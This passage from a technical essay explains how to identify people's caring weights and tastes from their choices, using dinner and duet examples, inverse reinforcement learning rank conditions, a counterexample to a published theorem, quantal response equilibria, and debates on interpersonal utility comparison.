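Her slope is now κ / (1 + κ), which equals 0.3 when κ is about 0.43. Blume and colleagues start from individual payoffs of this kind and derive the linear equations that economists usually estimate. They find that conformity and complementarity produce equations of the same form, so researchers cannot tell the two apart from data on people's characteristics and behaviour without further assumptions. They assume conformity in the rest of their analysis, so their optimistic conclusion about identification holds once a researcher has decided which motive is at work.

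The choice between complementarity and conformity matters for policy. Boucher and Fortin (2015) show this with a wage subsidy in *Some Challenges in the Empirics of the Effects of Networks*, and their argument also applies to the offices. Suppose an employer hands out vouchers that would lead someone without colleagues to eat out one more time a month. If b = 0.5 comes from complementarity, each person's extra meals encourage the others, and the average rises by 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 meals. Economists call this amplification a social multiplier, and many studies compute it directly from b. But if b = 0.5 comes from conformity, the average rises by only 1, because everyone increases by the same amount, so the gaps between colleagues stay the same and nobody has a reason to adjust further.

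Boucher and Fortin also propose a way to tell the motives apart, using people who have no peers. These people choose a = x. If the partner's behaviour stays fixed, a person with a partner responds to their own taste as strongly as someone without peers under complementarity. Under conformity they respond less, because they also want to match their partner. In the duet example, suppose one more unit of taste adds an hour of practice for people without partners. The slope of 0.3 comes from complementarity if that unit also adds an hour for people with partners, and from conformity if it adds only 0.7 hours.

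Boucher, Rendall and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a General Theory of Peer Effects*, applied this idea to a survey of more than 70,000 American teenagers in 134 schools. They estimated both motives for ten activities, using the term "spillover" for complementarity. The two numbers in each row of this table add up to the total response to friends' behaviour.

| Activity | Spillover | Conformity |
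|---|---|---|
| Grades | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Exercise | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Study effort | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Smoking | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| Drinking | −0.05 | 0.64 |

The pattern is believable, since able friends seem to help with grades, while smoking and drinking look more like fitting in. Boucher and colleagues also find that the average friend is often the wrong benchmark. For grades, the right benchmark is close to the grade of the best-performing friend. A planner who wants the best total outcome would subsidise everyone if peer effects were pure spillovers, but would subsidise some students and tax others if they were pure conformity.

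The estimated split between spillovers and conformity depends heavily on the 14 to 15 percent of students who reported no friends. Boucher and colleagues have to assume that characteristics such as age and gender affect these students' private benefits in the same way as everyone else's, which they acknowledge can be a strong assumption. A teenager without friends may well study, smoke or exercise for different reasons. When they repeated the analysis without these students, the results about which friends matter were broadly similar for most activities. But this analysis cannot separate spillovers from conformity, so it does not test the split. Boucher and colleagues also treat friendships as given, although smokers may seek out other smokers.

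Even a perfect split would not reveal caring. Suppose Ann and Bob have both motives, and Ann also cares about Bob. She then takes into account that a gap between them bothers him too, and her best choice is

a_A = [x_A + (φ + κ)(1 + λ_A) a_B] / [1 + κ (1 + λ_A)].

The caring weight λ_A multiplies φ and κ by the same factor, 1 + λ_A. The assistant can work out φ(1 + λ_A) and κ(1 + λ_A) from people without partners, which gives the relative strength of the two motives but not the factor itself. An apparently strong wish to fit in could be a weaker wish combined with concern for a friend who would hate to be the odd one out.

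### What the assistant has to know about payoffs

In the simple duet, the assistant could calculate Ann's caring weight if it knew φ, because

λ_A = slope / φ − 1.

At φ = 0.2, a slope of 0.3 gives λ_A = 0.5, but a small error in φ changes this estimate a lot. If the assistant believes that φ is 0.25, it gets 0.2, which means Ann cares only slightly about Bob, and if it believes that φ is 0.15, it gets 1, which means she values his gains as much as her own. In the kitchen, the assistant would need to know g and have separate evidence of x_A, such as how much Ann cleans when she lives alone.

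The form of the payoffs matters as much as the numbers. An assistant that applied the duet formula to the kitchen would try to infer caring from a slope that is always zero. An assistant that mistook conformity for complementarity would use the wrong value on the right-hand side of the equation above.

Sometimes the payoffs are on record, as when a pay scheme sets how much one worker earns from another's output, but there is no record of how much Ann's practice improves Bob's evening. Manski recommended that economists supplement behavioural data with controlled experiments and careful questions about how people see their interactions. For the duet, the assistant could begin by asking Bob how much it bothers him when Ann hasn't practised.

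## How can watching the same people in different groups separate the two?

Suppose Cara, who strongly prefers Italian (x_C = −2), joins Ann and Bob's circle. The three eat together only in pairs, but each pair does so regularly and takes turns choosing for both. Ann's and Bob's own preferences are x_A = 3 and x_B = 1, and they care mildly about each other, with λ_A = 0.5 and λ_B = 0.2. Cara counts her friends' gains as much as her own, so λ_C = 1. Everyone's noise parameter β is 1, and for now the assistant is given this value. After watching for long enough, it has also learned all six habits exactly.

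| Who chooses | For themselves and | Log-odds of Thai | Picks Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Bob | 3.5 | 97% |
| Ann | Cara | 2 | 88% |
| Bob | Ann | 1.6 | 83% |
| Bob | Cara | 0.6 | 65% |
| Cara | Ann | 1 | 73% |
| Cara | Bob | −1 | 27% |

When Cara takes Bob's place, Ann's log-odds fall from 3.5 to 2. Ann's own taste is the same on both evenings, so the whole difference comes from her concern for whoever is with her. The same goes for Bob and Cara, which gives

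λ_A (x_B − x_C) = 1.5

λ_B (x_A − x_C) = 1

λ_C (x_A − x_B) = 2.

If Bob's taste for Thai were known to exceed Cara's by 3, the assistant could divide 1.5 by 3 to get Ann's caring weight. Their tastes aren't known in advance, but the assistant also observes Bob's and Cara's choices. It therefore has six equations for six unknowns (three tastes and three caring weights), whereas observing only Ann and Bob gave it two equations for four unknowns.

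### Six equations, three solutions

Having as many equations as unknowns guarantees a single solution only in special cases, such as independent linear equations. Here the unknowns multiply each other. Using the three equations above to replace the weights, and then eliminating x_B and x_C, leaves a cubic equation for Ann's taste:

(x_A − 3)(4x_A² − 4.81x_A − 0.53) = 0.

It has three real roots, 3, about 1.30 and about −0.10, and each leads to a complete explanation of all six habits.

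| x_A | x_B | x_C | λ_A | λ_B | λ_C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1.30 | 5.24 | 1.66 | 0.42 | −2.79 | −0.51 |
| −0.10 | 1.50 | 0.87 | 2.41 | −1.03 | −1.25 |

The top row shows the true values. In the other two rows, Cara likes Thai, and she picks Italian when she is with Bob only because he likes Thai even more and she wants to spoil his evening. Bob is spiteful too, and his weight of −2.79 means he would give up almost three units of his own enjoyment to reduce a friend's by one.

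This is still much better than watching a single pair, where almost any two caring weights would fit. But all three rows fit the data perfectly, so an algorithm that searches for the best fit could stop at one of the wrong rows without any sign of an error.

### What rules out the wrong explanations?

The assistant can separate the two by watching Ann eat alone, because her log-odds of picking Thai are then x_A. She picks Thai 95 percent of the time if the top row is right, 79 percent if x_A is 1.30 and 47 percent if it is −0.10. If the assistant can watch both Ann and Bob eat alone, it doesn't need Cara. Their solo meals show that x_A = 3 and x_B = 1, and Ann's choices with Bob then give λ_A = (3.5 − 3) / 1 = 0.5. This works as long as Bob isn't indifferent between the cuisines and Ann wants the same food alone as in company.

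If nobody eats alone, the assistant can look at another kind of choice to which the same caring weights apply. Suppose the friends also pick films in pairs, and their tastes for comedies over thrillers are 1 for Ann, −1 for Bob and 2 for Cara. Swapping companions changes the log-odds by −1.5 for Ann, −0.2 for Bob and 2 for Cara. Dividing each change by the chooser's caring weight gives the gap between the two companions' tastes. With the true weights, Ann likes comedies 2 units more than Bob, and Bob likes them 3 units less than Cara. Ann should therefore like them 1 unit less than Cara, which matches the gap from Bob's choices. With the weights from the x_A = 1.30 row, the first two gaps add up to −7.5, but Bob's choices give a gap of 0.07. The remaining row fails as well. Films would not help if everyone's taste in films were a scaled copy of their taste in food, because the weights in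 the wrong rows would then fit the film choices too.

Adding a fourth friend can also separate tastes from weights. Suppose Dan, whose taste for Thai is 2, starts eating with each of the others. When they choose for him, their log-odds are 4 for Ann, 1.4 for Bob and 0 for Cara. With the true tastes and weights, all three numbers imply that Dan's taste is 2. In the x_A = 1.30 row they imply 6.4, 1.4 and 3.3, which can't all be right, and the x_A = −0.10 row also gives three conflicting answers. In general, m people who eat in pairs give m(m − 1) log-odds for 2m unknowns. Four people give 12 log-odds for 8 unknowns, and the surplus grows with each new friend.

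The assistant could also assume that nobody is spiteful, which leaves only the top row. This is easy, but the dinners don't test that assumption, and it doesn't always leave only one explanation. If Bob's caring weight were 0.9 instead of 0.2, the six habits would also fit weights of about 0.12, 0.35 and 3.4, all positive. To exclude that explanation, the assistant would also have to assume that Cara doesn't value her friends' gains at more than three times her own.

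### When changing the company teaches nothing

Now suppose that Cara likes Thai as much as Bob does, so x_C = 1, and everything else stays the same. Ann's log-odds are 3.5 with either of them. We learn nothing about her caring weight from the swap, because both companions give her the same reason to lean towards Thai.

The assistant still can't tell whether Ann is selfish when it also sees Bob's and Cara's choices. The six habits fit the truth, but they also fit an explanation in which Ann is selfish, with tastes of 3.5, 0.99 and 1.21 and caring weights of 0, 0.17 and 0.80 for Ann, Bob and Cara. Nobody in this explanation is spiteful, and every number is believable. Watching Ann eat alone could separate the two explanations in principle, but she would pick Thai 95 percent of the time under one and 97 percent under the other, so telling them apart would take hundreds of solo dinners. The assistant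 therefore needs companions who want different things, and adding more like-minded friends won't help much.

All of this assumes that Ann cares equally about everyone. If Ann, Bob and Cara each had a separate weight for each of the other two, there would be six weights and three tastes, which makes nine unknowns for six equations. Adding more friends wouldn't help, because m people would have m(m − 1) weights and m tastes, leaving the assistant m equations short. Watching each person spend an evening alone would supply the missing m equations. When the assistant can get them, these observations are therefore more dependable than watching the same people in different groups.

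### Villin and Dimitrakakis's model

Villin and Dimitrakakis put the idea of changing the company into a general model, in which people act repeatedly and their actions affect what happens next. Person i belongs to a group g of n people. In situation s, everyone acts at the same time, and a is the list of their actions. The effective reward of person i is

R_{g,i}(s, a) = r_i(s, a_i) + [λ_i / (n − 1)] Σ r_k(s, a_k),

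where r_i is their self-regarding reward and the sum runs over the other members of the group. Because λ_i applies to the others' average, a group of four is fully cooperative when everyone's weight is 3, not 1. A group of any size is zero-sum when everyone's weight is −1.

The model assumes, as in the restaurant example, that people know each other's self-regarding rewards and that each person has the same caring weight in any company. It also assumes that a person's self-regarding reward depends only on the situation and their own action. Villin and Dimitrakakis argue that this last assumption doesn't limit the model, because any effect people have on each other can be built into the situation.

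It does change how caring shows up in behaviour, though. Bob's current reward depends on the situation and his own action, so it is the same whichever action Ann takes and drops out when she compares two actions. She can help or hurt him only by changing the situations he will face later. If the discount factor γ is zero, so that nobody gives weight to the future, her log-odds of choosing one action over another depend only on her own rewards for the two. She would then behave the same way whether she wanted to help Bob or harm him, as long as her own tastes were the same.

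The dinners fit this model only if tonight's choice determines what the pair eats tomorrow. The assistant then faces an earlier problem, because even a lone diner's reward is ambiguous once her actions have consequences. Villin and Dimitrakakis borrow their solution to that problem from work on single agents.

### One person in two environments

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) studies what a learner can infer from watching people with the same reward act in different environments. Ann's walk into town shows why this helps. The assistant couldn't tell whether she put up with the walk to get Thai food or loved walking when the bridge was always open. Suppose it can also watch her in a place where the bridge is closed half the time. If she walks for the food, setting out is worth −1 + 0.5 × 0.9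 × 4 = 0.8, so she stays at home to cook, which is worth 2. If she loves the walk, setting out is still worth 2.6, so she goes.

The general argument starts from a formula for the rewards that fit one environment. Write π(a|s) for how often the person takes action a in situation s, and v(s) for the value of being in s, meaning the total reward they can expect from there on. With noisy choices, the reward has to be

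r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The learner observes π but not v, and any choice of v gives exactly one reward that explains the behaviour. With |S| situations, it is therefore free to choose |S| numbers.

A second environment supplies another formula of the same kind, with its own π, T and v. Since the reward is the same in both, the learner can set the two formulas equal, and r disappears:

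[v₁(s) − γ Σ T₁(s′|s, a) v₁(s′)] − [v₂(s) − γ Σ T₂(s′|s, a) v₂(s′)] = (1/β) [log π₂(a|s) − log π₁(a|s)].

The learner knows the right-hand side. The left-hand side contains 2|S| unknown values, with one linear equation for each combination of situation and action. One ambiguity always remains, because adding a constant to every reward changes nobody's behaviour. Rolland and colleagues prove that this is the only ambiguity if and only if the system's matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, which means that the system has 2|S| − 1 independent equations.

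Cao, Cohen and Szpruch had already found an equivalent condition, but their version is hard to check. A computer can calculate the rank in a moment. Rolland and colleagues randomly generated 100 pairs of environments with 18 situations and five actions, and got the required rank of 35 for all 100.

More realistic environments can fail the test. If the situation includes something that changes independently of people's actions and of everything else, such as the weather, no number of environments is enough to identify the reward. A bonus for sunny days would not change any decision, so watching decisions can't reveal it. In a standard model of business investment, where a firm's productivity fluctuates in this way, the rank was 552 when identification required 799. Some purposes don't require recovering the reward. In a simulated grid with changing winds, Rolland and colleagues couldn't recover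 it, but after watching four environments they could find the best behaviour for winds they had not seen.

### Companions as environments

In Villin and Dimitrakakis's approach, Ann's companions play the same role as the bridge. If tomorrow's dinner depends on what both members of a pair do tonight, the same action by Ann leads to a different dinner with Bob than with Cara. Moving her from one group to another therefore changes her environment without changing her tastes.

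Their first result, Proposition 1, is the one described earlier. A learner that sees only one group and already knows all the caring weights can recover each self-regarding reward only up to a bonus like the lone diner's.

Corollary 1 adds a second group. For each of Ann's actions a, let T_a be the table of probabilities of moving from every situation to every other when she takes that action and Bob behaves as he usually does with her. Let T′_a be the same table with Cara in Bob's place, and let I be the identity matrix. The rank condition takes the rows

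[ I − γT_a , I − γT′_a ]

for every action, stacks them into one tall matrix, and requires that

rank = 2|S| − 1.

In words, Ann's two companions must make her actions lead to sufficiently different futures. If they do, and the caring weights are known, the learner can recover her rewards up to a shift that depends on the situation but not on her action (Corollary 1). The shift is the same constant everywhere if she is selfish, but more ambiguity can remain if she isn't, because the learner could credit her with more enjoyment of Thai evenings and her companions with less. Observing every person in two groups that satisfy the rank condition removes this ambiguity, because it determines the companions' rewards too. Each person's rewards are then known up to a constant (Corollary 2).

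Theorem 1 no longer assumes that the learner knows the caring weights. For n + 1 people who meet in groups of n, the learner can recover every caring weight exactly, and every self-regarding reward up to a constant, if and only if each person appears in two groups that satisfy the rank condition. Villin and Dimitrakakis call it remarkable that hiding the weights adds no further ambiguity.

Three groups can be enough for the theorem to apply. With n + 1 people, every group of n leaves out one person. Two groups are not enough, because anyone left out of one appears only in the other. If three groups each leave out a different person, those three people appear twice and everyone else appears three times. So for 11 friends who dine ten at a time, three dinners with different guest lists could be enough, provided that the rank condition holds and the assistant sees plenty of behaviour at each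 dinner.

### Does the rank condition guarantee the answer?

The rank condition depends only on how actions lead from one situation to another. The restaurant example suggests that this isn't enough, because the answer there also depended on what people wanted. Two simple cases confirm this.

Suppose Bob's and Cara's rewards don't depend on what happens. No outcome is then better for them than another, so Ann behaves the same way whether she adores or despises them. But Bob and Cara may still behave differently from each other, because one may care about Ann more than the other does. The same action by Ann then leads to different futures with Bob than with Cara, and the rank condition can hold.

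Or suppose there is only one situation, which repeats forever. Nothing anyone does changes the future, so people's behavior doesn't show how much they care about others. The matrix has rank 1, which is what the condition requires, since 2 × 1 − 1 = 1.

These cases are unusual, and one could exclude them with a small extra assumption. A more serious problem lies in the structure of the proof. Villin and Dimitrakakis imagine changing Ann's caring weight by some amount δ and ask what else could change to keep everyone's behaviour the same. They consider three possibilities:

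- The values that Ann attaches to situations could change. The rank condition allows these to shift only by a constant, whereas the change in her concern for others varies from one situation to another. (This is the step that fails when the others' rewards are constant.)
- Her own rewards could change. They would have to offset δ times her companions' average reward, and the offset would have to be the same in both groups. Villin and Dimitrakakis rule this out because her companions behave differently in the two groups. But people who behave differently can still have the same tastes, like the Bob and Cara who both liked Thai by one unit.
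- The rewards of her companions could change. All of them would have to be multiplied by λ_A / (λ_A + δ), and this would show up in the companions' own choices.

From this they conclude that no combination of adjustments can hide a change in a caring weight. But they rule out the adjustments only one at a time. In the wrong rows of the restaurant table, every taste and every weight differs from the truth, and the differences cancel out.

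The same thing can happen in their model. Suppose each pair of friends has dinner every evening and then votes, separately, on tomorrow's restaurant. If both vote for Thai, they get it with 95 percent probability. Otherwise, the probability is 5 percent. The two situations are a Thai evening and an Italian one, and people's enjoyment depends only on which one they are in. When Ann is with Bob, the difference between her effective rewards for the two evenings is x_A + λ_A x_B, which is 3.5. The other five differences are also the same as in the restaurant example. All three rows of the table therefore give everyone the same effective rewards in every pair. This means they describe the same three games, so no voting record can show which row is correct.

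The rank condition still holds. In this game it requires only that a person's two companions vote for Thai at different rates. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, each pair has an equilibrium with the following rates.

| Pair | Votes for Thai |
|---|---|
| Ann and Bob | Ann 90%, Bob 76% |
| Ann and Cara | Ann 74%, Cara 65% |
| Bob and Cara | Bob 55%, Cara 39% |

Ann's companion votes for Thai 76 percent of the time in one pair and 65 percent in the other. For Bob, the figures are 90 and 39 percent, and for Cara, 74 and 55 percent. Each of the three thus appears in two groups that satisfy the condition. Theorem 1 implies that the assistant can then recover their caring weights exactly, but Ann's weight could still be 0.5, 0.42 or 2.41, so the theorem is false as stated.

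One difficulty is that the condition comes from a different problem. In the work of Rolland and colleagues, the person has the same reward in both environments, so the learner can eliminate that reward. But when Ann moves from Bob to Cara, her effective reward changes along with her environment.

The counterexample uses the smallest possible setting, and the remedies from the restaurant also apply here. If the friends also voted on a third cuisine, the three pairs would give 12 differences in effective reward to determine nine unknowns, and the wrong explanations would usually fail. The games in which Villin and Dimitrakakis tested their algorithms have between 16 and several thousand situations, so this kind of coincidence is unlikely there. Their central idea still holds: seeing people in different company helps to separate taste from caring. But meeting the rank condition doesn't guarantee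 that the separation has worked, and a condition that did guarantee it would have to involve people's tastes as well as the transitions.

Checking the rank is also harder with companions than with bridges. A small error in the transition probabilities can change the rank of a matrix, so Rolland and colleagues require a safety margin. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and an error of up to 0.01 in each transition matrix, the number they use to test the estimated matrix has to exceed about 0.025. In a group, the transition probabilities depend partly on the companions' habits, which the assistant also has to estimate. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that the condition is hard to verify. They suggest using whatever groups are available and measuring the remaining uncertainty with a Bayesian method.

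### What if a group has several equilibria?

The café game had several quantal response equilibria at β = 4. This contradicts Villin and Dimitrakakis's general claim that the equilibrium is unique, which they take from Freihaut and Ramponi. Freihaut and Ramponi rely on *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021). But Leonardos and colleagues prove uniqueness only for networks of competitive games, in which some weighted sum of everyone's payoffs is always zero. Friends who care about each other are not usually in such a game.

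Other proofs of uniqueness also come with conditions. *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2022) adds an assumption about the players' costs. Wang (2026), in *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points*, proves that there is only one equilibrium if β, multiplied by a measure of how strongly people's choices feed back on each other, is below 2. Wang also shows that this limit can't be raised in general. In the simplest example, with two actions, there is one equilibrium up to β = 2 and three above that. The café game in which Ann and Bob both want to meet follows the same equation, so it has the same threshold.

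Other small games can also have several equilibria. Bland (2026), in *Approximate computation and estimation of quantal response equilibrium through simulation*, gives the example of an asymmetric game of chicken in which two players each have two options. It has one equilibrium when choices are very noisy, but three when the noise parameter is 1.5. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proved that in almost all games the logit version selects a unique Nash equilibrium as errors vanish, but this doesn't rule out several equilibria at a given level of noise.

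This is only a limited problem for the identification results, because Proposition 1, the two corollaries and Theorem 1 all work backwards from observed behaviour, using equations that hold in any equilibrium. The flaw in Theorem 1 is therefore unrelated to uniqueness. The results do need each group to stay in the same equilibrium while the assistant is watching. Suppose Ann and Bob want to meet, β is 4, and they spend half the year at one café and half at the other. If the assistant records only how often each of them visits each café, they will appear to choose at random, and it will learn nothing about whether they want to meet.

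Having a unique equilibrium matters more when the assistant works forwards, from rewards to behaviour. One of Villin and Dimitrakakis's algorithms does this to test each candidate explanation, computing the equilibrium it implies and comparing that with the data. If there are several equilibria and the algorithm computes the wrong one, it may reject the true tastes and caring weights.

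## In what units is caring measured?

So far, everyone has had the same noise parameter, β. Ann's caring weight measures how much she values Bob's gains relative to her own, so the assistant needs a way to tell when a gain to Bob is equal to a gain to Ann. With a shared β, it treats the two gains as equal if Bob's gain affects his choices as strongly as Ann's gain affects hers.

Some people choose more carefully than others. Suppose each friend has their own noise parameter, β_i, and the assistant watches everyone eat alone as well as in pairs. Bob's log-odds of picking Thai when he is alone are β_B x_B. The assistant learns this product but not its two factors, because a strong taste with careless choosing produces the same choices as a mild taste with careful choosing.

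When Ann picks for herself and Bob, her log-odds are

β_A (x_A + λ_A x_B) = β_A x_A + (λ_A β_A / β_B) × β_B x_B.

The assistant knows the left-hand side from their dinners together, and it knows β_A x_A and β_B x_B from their solo meals. It can therefore solve for the term in brackets, which we can call μ_AB:

μ_AB = λ_A β_A / β_B.

If everyone has the same β, the noise parameters cancel and μ_AB is Ann's caring weight, even if the assistant doesn't know β. If Ann's and Bob's β differ, μ_AB depends on both Ann's caring and how reliably she and Bob choose.

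### One careless friend

This example uses the same tastes and caring weights as the example with Cara (x_A = 3, x_B = 1 and x_C = −2, with λ_A = 0.5, λ_B = 0.2 and λ_C = 1), but Bob's β is now 0.5, while Ann's and Cara's are still 1. Bob now picks Thai 62 percent of the time when he eats alone, instead of 73 percent. Ann's log-odds are still 3 when she is alone and 3.5 when she picks for Bob. Bob's taste therefore shifts her log-odds by 0.5, as much as it shifts his own, so μ_AB = 1.

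An assistant that gives everyone a β of 1 would conclude that Ann values Bob's gains as much as her own. She looks twice as caring as she is, and Bob looks half as caring as he is, only because he chooses more erratically than she does.

| | Bob chooses erratically | Bob chooses as reliably as Ann |
|---|---|---|
| β_B | 0.5 | 1 |
| Bob's taste for Thai, x_B | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ann's caring weight, λ_A | 0.5 | 1 |
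| Bob's caring weight, λ_B | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Both columns predict exactly the same choices, alone and together. The assistant can still learn whether each person is kind, selfish or spiteful, because noise parameters are positive and can't change the sign of μ. It can also learn the product of Ann's and Bob's caring weights, which is 0.1 in both columns, but not the size of either weight.

Villin and Dimitrakakis define a separate noise parameter for each person, then make them all equal "for simplicity". They also assume that everyone's rewards lie within the same limits, which are 0 and 1 in their experiments. These assumptions are harmless in a simulation, where the researchers set the rewards and noise themselves, but both can be wrong for real people. For example, if Bob has a nut allergy, the difference in reward between his best and worst dinners may be much larger than Ann's.

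### How a third friend can help

If each person cares equally about everyone, a third friend is enough to find the missing unit. Ann then gives Bob's and Cara's gains the same weight, so any difference between μ_AB and μ_AC must come from Bob's and Cara's noise parameters:

μ_AB / μ_AC = β_C / β_B.

In the example, μ_AB is 1 and μ_AC is 0.5, so Cara's β is twice Bob's. The assistant can use this ratio to correct Bob's apparent concern for Cara, μ_BC, which is 0.1:

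λ_B = μ_AB μ_BC / μ_AC = 1 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2.

The same method gives the correct weights for Ann and Cara, but it requires somebody to care about the person being measured. If Ann and Cara were both selfish, Bob's tastes would never affect their choices, and the assistant would have nothing to compare his unit with. If they cared only slightly, the assistant would be dividing one small, imprecise number by another.

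Three friends provide six values of μ for only five unknowns (three caring weights and two ratios of noise parameters), so the assistant can use the extra value as a check. Ann's choices imply that Cara's β is twice Bob's, and Cara's choices imply that Ann's β is also twice Bob's. Ann and Cara should therefore have the same β, and Bob's choices confirm this, because μ_BA and μ_BC are equal. If the three comparisons had disagreed, at least one friend would have to care about the other two unequally.

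But the check can't detect every kind of favouritism. Suppose everyone has a β of 1, and Ann and Cara each care twice as much about Bob as about each other. This gives the same six values, so we can't tell from them whether Bob is an erratic chooser with strong tastes or a steady chooser with mild tastes who is everyone's favourite.

A group of m friends provides m(m − 1) values of μ. If caring depends on the recipient and noise differs between people, the assistant has to use these values to find m(m − 1) caring weights and m − 1 ratios of noise parameters, so it is m − 1 equations short. It can allow for unequal noise or for unequal caring, but it needs outside information to allow for both.

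### Can we compare two people's satisfaction?

Giving everyone the same β puts different people's gains on one scale, which economists call an interpersonal comparison of utility. Lionel Robbins made the classic case against treating such comparisons as science in his 1932 *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*. Observers who disagree about whether a man prefers one thing to another can ask him or watch what he does. Robbins thought neither method could show whether the man gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than someone else gets from £2,000, because nobody can look into another person's mind. If a man claimed that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction as others from the same income, nobody could prove him wrong. In our model, accepting his claim would mean multiplying each member's tastes by ten and dividing their β by ten, which leaves all their solo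 choices unchanged.

Robbins didn't think people should stop making these comparisons. He accepted that treating everyone as equally capable of satisfaction can be convenient, but he regarded this as a convention or a value judgement.

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that Robbins and others exaggerated the difficulty. Someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert will wonder which friend would enjoy it most. Harsanyi distinguishes this comparison of gains from comparisons of how well off people are overall. Caring weights require only comparisons of gains, so the assistant doesn't need to know whether Bob is happier than Ann. Harsanyi argues that people's tastes differ because of their genes, education and experience, and that the same psychological laws turn these into satisfaction in everyone. We know little about those laws, so we often misjudge other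 people's satisfaction, especially across cultures, but these mistakes don't make the judgements meaningless. He concedes that he might be unable to tell how much admirers of a very esoteric kind of abstract art enjoy it.

This is a good reply to the charge that comparisons are meaningless, but it doesn't give the assistant a way to make them. To discover the laws, researchers would first have to measure different people's satisfaction on a common scale, which they don't know how to do. In *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, Gandjour (2024) concludes that another of Harsanyi's models and several recent ones also provide no way to compare the strength of different people's preferences.

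In *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) argue that choices can provide the scale. They develop Francis Edgeworth's 1881 idea of using the smallest difference a person notices as the unit of satisfaction. Psychologists usually define this just noticeable difference as one that people identify correctly 75 percent of the time. Under the logit rule it equals about 1.1/β, so counting everyone's just noticeable differences as equal means giving everyone the same β.

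Argenziano and Gilboa support this with a theorem. It assumes that when two outcomes differ for only one person, society prefers one exactly when that person does, and treats them as equivalent if the person can't tell them apart. It follows, at least when outcomes are whole numbers of noticeable steps apart, that society must add up everyone's utilities, each divided by that person's just noticeable difference. They think this matches common moral intuitions. A disabled driver notices every extra hundred metres from the car park, while a healthy driver may not, so the disabled driver should get the nearer space.

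Argenziano and Gilboa also discuss a case where the rule seems unfair. If a wine connoisseur and a novice have to share a fine bottle and an ordinary one, the connoisseur gets the fine one because she notices many more steps between them. They answer that the novice could learn to appreciate good wine, so a model covering several periods might give him some of it now. This answer doesn't help with Bob, who may choose erratically because he is tired or finds menus boring, and still enjoy his dinner as much as anyone. The rule would then count his dinner half as much, even though he enjoys it no less. Since β reflects attention as well as strength of feeling, it is a questionable unit of satisfaction.

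The method with three friends doesn't refute Robbins either, because it relies on comparisons that the friends already make. Ann has some idea of how much a Thai dinner matters to Bob and to Cara, and assuming that she cares about them equally lets us put their preferences in a common unit. If she underestimates how strongly Bob feels, the assistant will too.

Without a common unit, the assistant can still use the values of μ and the solo meals to forecast what Ann will pick for Bob or Cara. It needs a common unit to say that Ann is more generous than Bob, or to decide whose dinner matters more.

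### Caring about someone's total satisfaction

The model also assumes that Ann cares only about how much Bob enjoys his own dinner. She might instead care about his overall satisfaction, which includes the pleasure he takes in other people's dinners. *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) examines when people who care about each other's overall satisfaction have concerns that determine definite preferences over outcomes.

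For two people, write U_A and U_B for their total satisfaction with Thai relative to Italian:

U_A = x_A + λ_A U_B

U_B = x_B + λ_B U_A.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

U_A = (x_A + λ_A x_B) / (1 − λ_A λ_B).

The numerator is Ann's effective preference from before. As long as λ_A λ_B is less than 1, the denominator is positive, so dividing by it doesn't change which option she prefers, and pairs rank their options as they did when they cared only about each other's dinners. With weights of 0.5 and 0.2, the denominator is 0.9, which has the same effect on Ann's choices as raising β by 11 percent. If both weights were 1, the denominator would be zero and there would generally be no solution, because each person's pleasure would keep increasing the other's without limit.

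In larger groups, this kind of caring can also change what people prefer. Suppose that all three friends eat together, that they have the same β, and that each person's weight applies in full to each companion. Let λ_A = 0.2, λ_B = 0.5 and λ_C = 0. Then

U_C = x_C

U_B = x_B + 0.5 (U_A + U_C)

U_A = x_A + 0.2 (U_B + U_C),

and solving for Ann gives

0.9 U_A = x_A + 0.2 x_B + 0.3 x_C.

Ann puts a weight of 0.2 on Bob's dinner and 0.3 on Cara's, so she appears to prefer Cara although she cares equally about both. When Cara enjoys her dinner, Ann is pleased for her and also pleased that Bob is pleased. When Bob enjoys his, Ann is pleased only for him, because Cara is selfish and takes no pleasure in it. More generally, Ann's weights on Bob and Cara are in the ratio (1 + λ_C) to (1 + λ_B), so if she cares about her friends at all, she seems to favour whichever of them cares less about other people.

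Ann's weights can also reflect her friends' grudges. If Bob disliked both Cara and Ann enough to put a caring weight of −0.5 on each, Ann's weight on Cara would fall to 0.1, half her weight on Bob, even though Ann has nothing against Cara.

An assistant that overlooked all this could get the caring weights wrong. In the original example, Bob puts a weight of 0.6 on Cara's dinner, so the formula for three friends gives λ_B = 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 0.4 instead of 0.5. The check with the extra value of μ wouldn't reveal the error, because with three people, caring about total satisfaction changes the six values in a way that different noise parameters could also explain.

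The assistant could find out by comparing dinners for two with dinners for three. When Ann and Cara eat without Bob, and he doesn't hear about it, Ann's weight on Cara's dinner is 0.2. If that weight rises to 0.3 when Bob joins them, Ann probably cares about Bob's total satisfaction.

### Warm glow

Ann may also enjoy being generous. Economists call this warm glow, following James Andreoni's 1990 paper *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*. Someone with this motive values the act of giving, whether or not they also care about its result.

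Suppose Ann doesn't care about her friends' dinners, but gets 0.5 units of pleasure from picking whatever her companion prefers. With β = 1, her log-odds when she picks for Bob are 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, the same as if her caring weight were 0.5. Her solo meals don't show which explanation is right, because she gets this pleasure only in company.

Cara's preference for Italian is twice as strong as Bob's for Thai, so when Ann picks for Cara, warm glow predicts log-odds of 2.5 and a caring weight of 0.5 predicts 2. But this test works only if the assistant can compare the strength of Bob's and Cara's preferences. If Cara's taste were −1 and her β were 2, her solo choices would look the same, but a caring weight of 0.5 would also predict 2.5.

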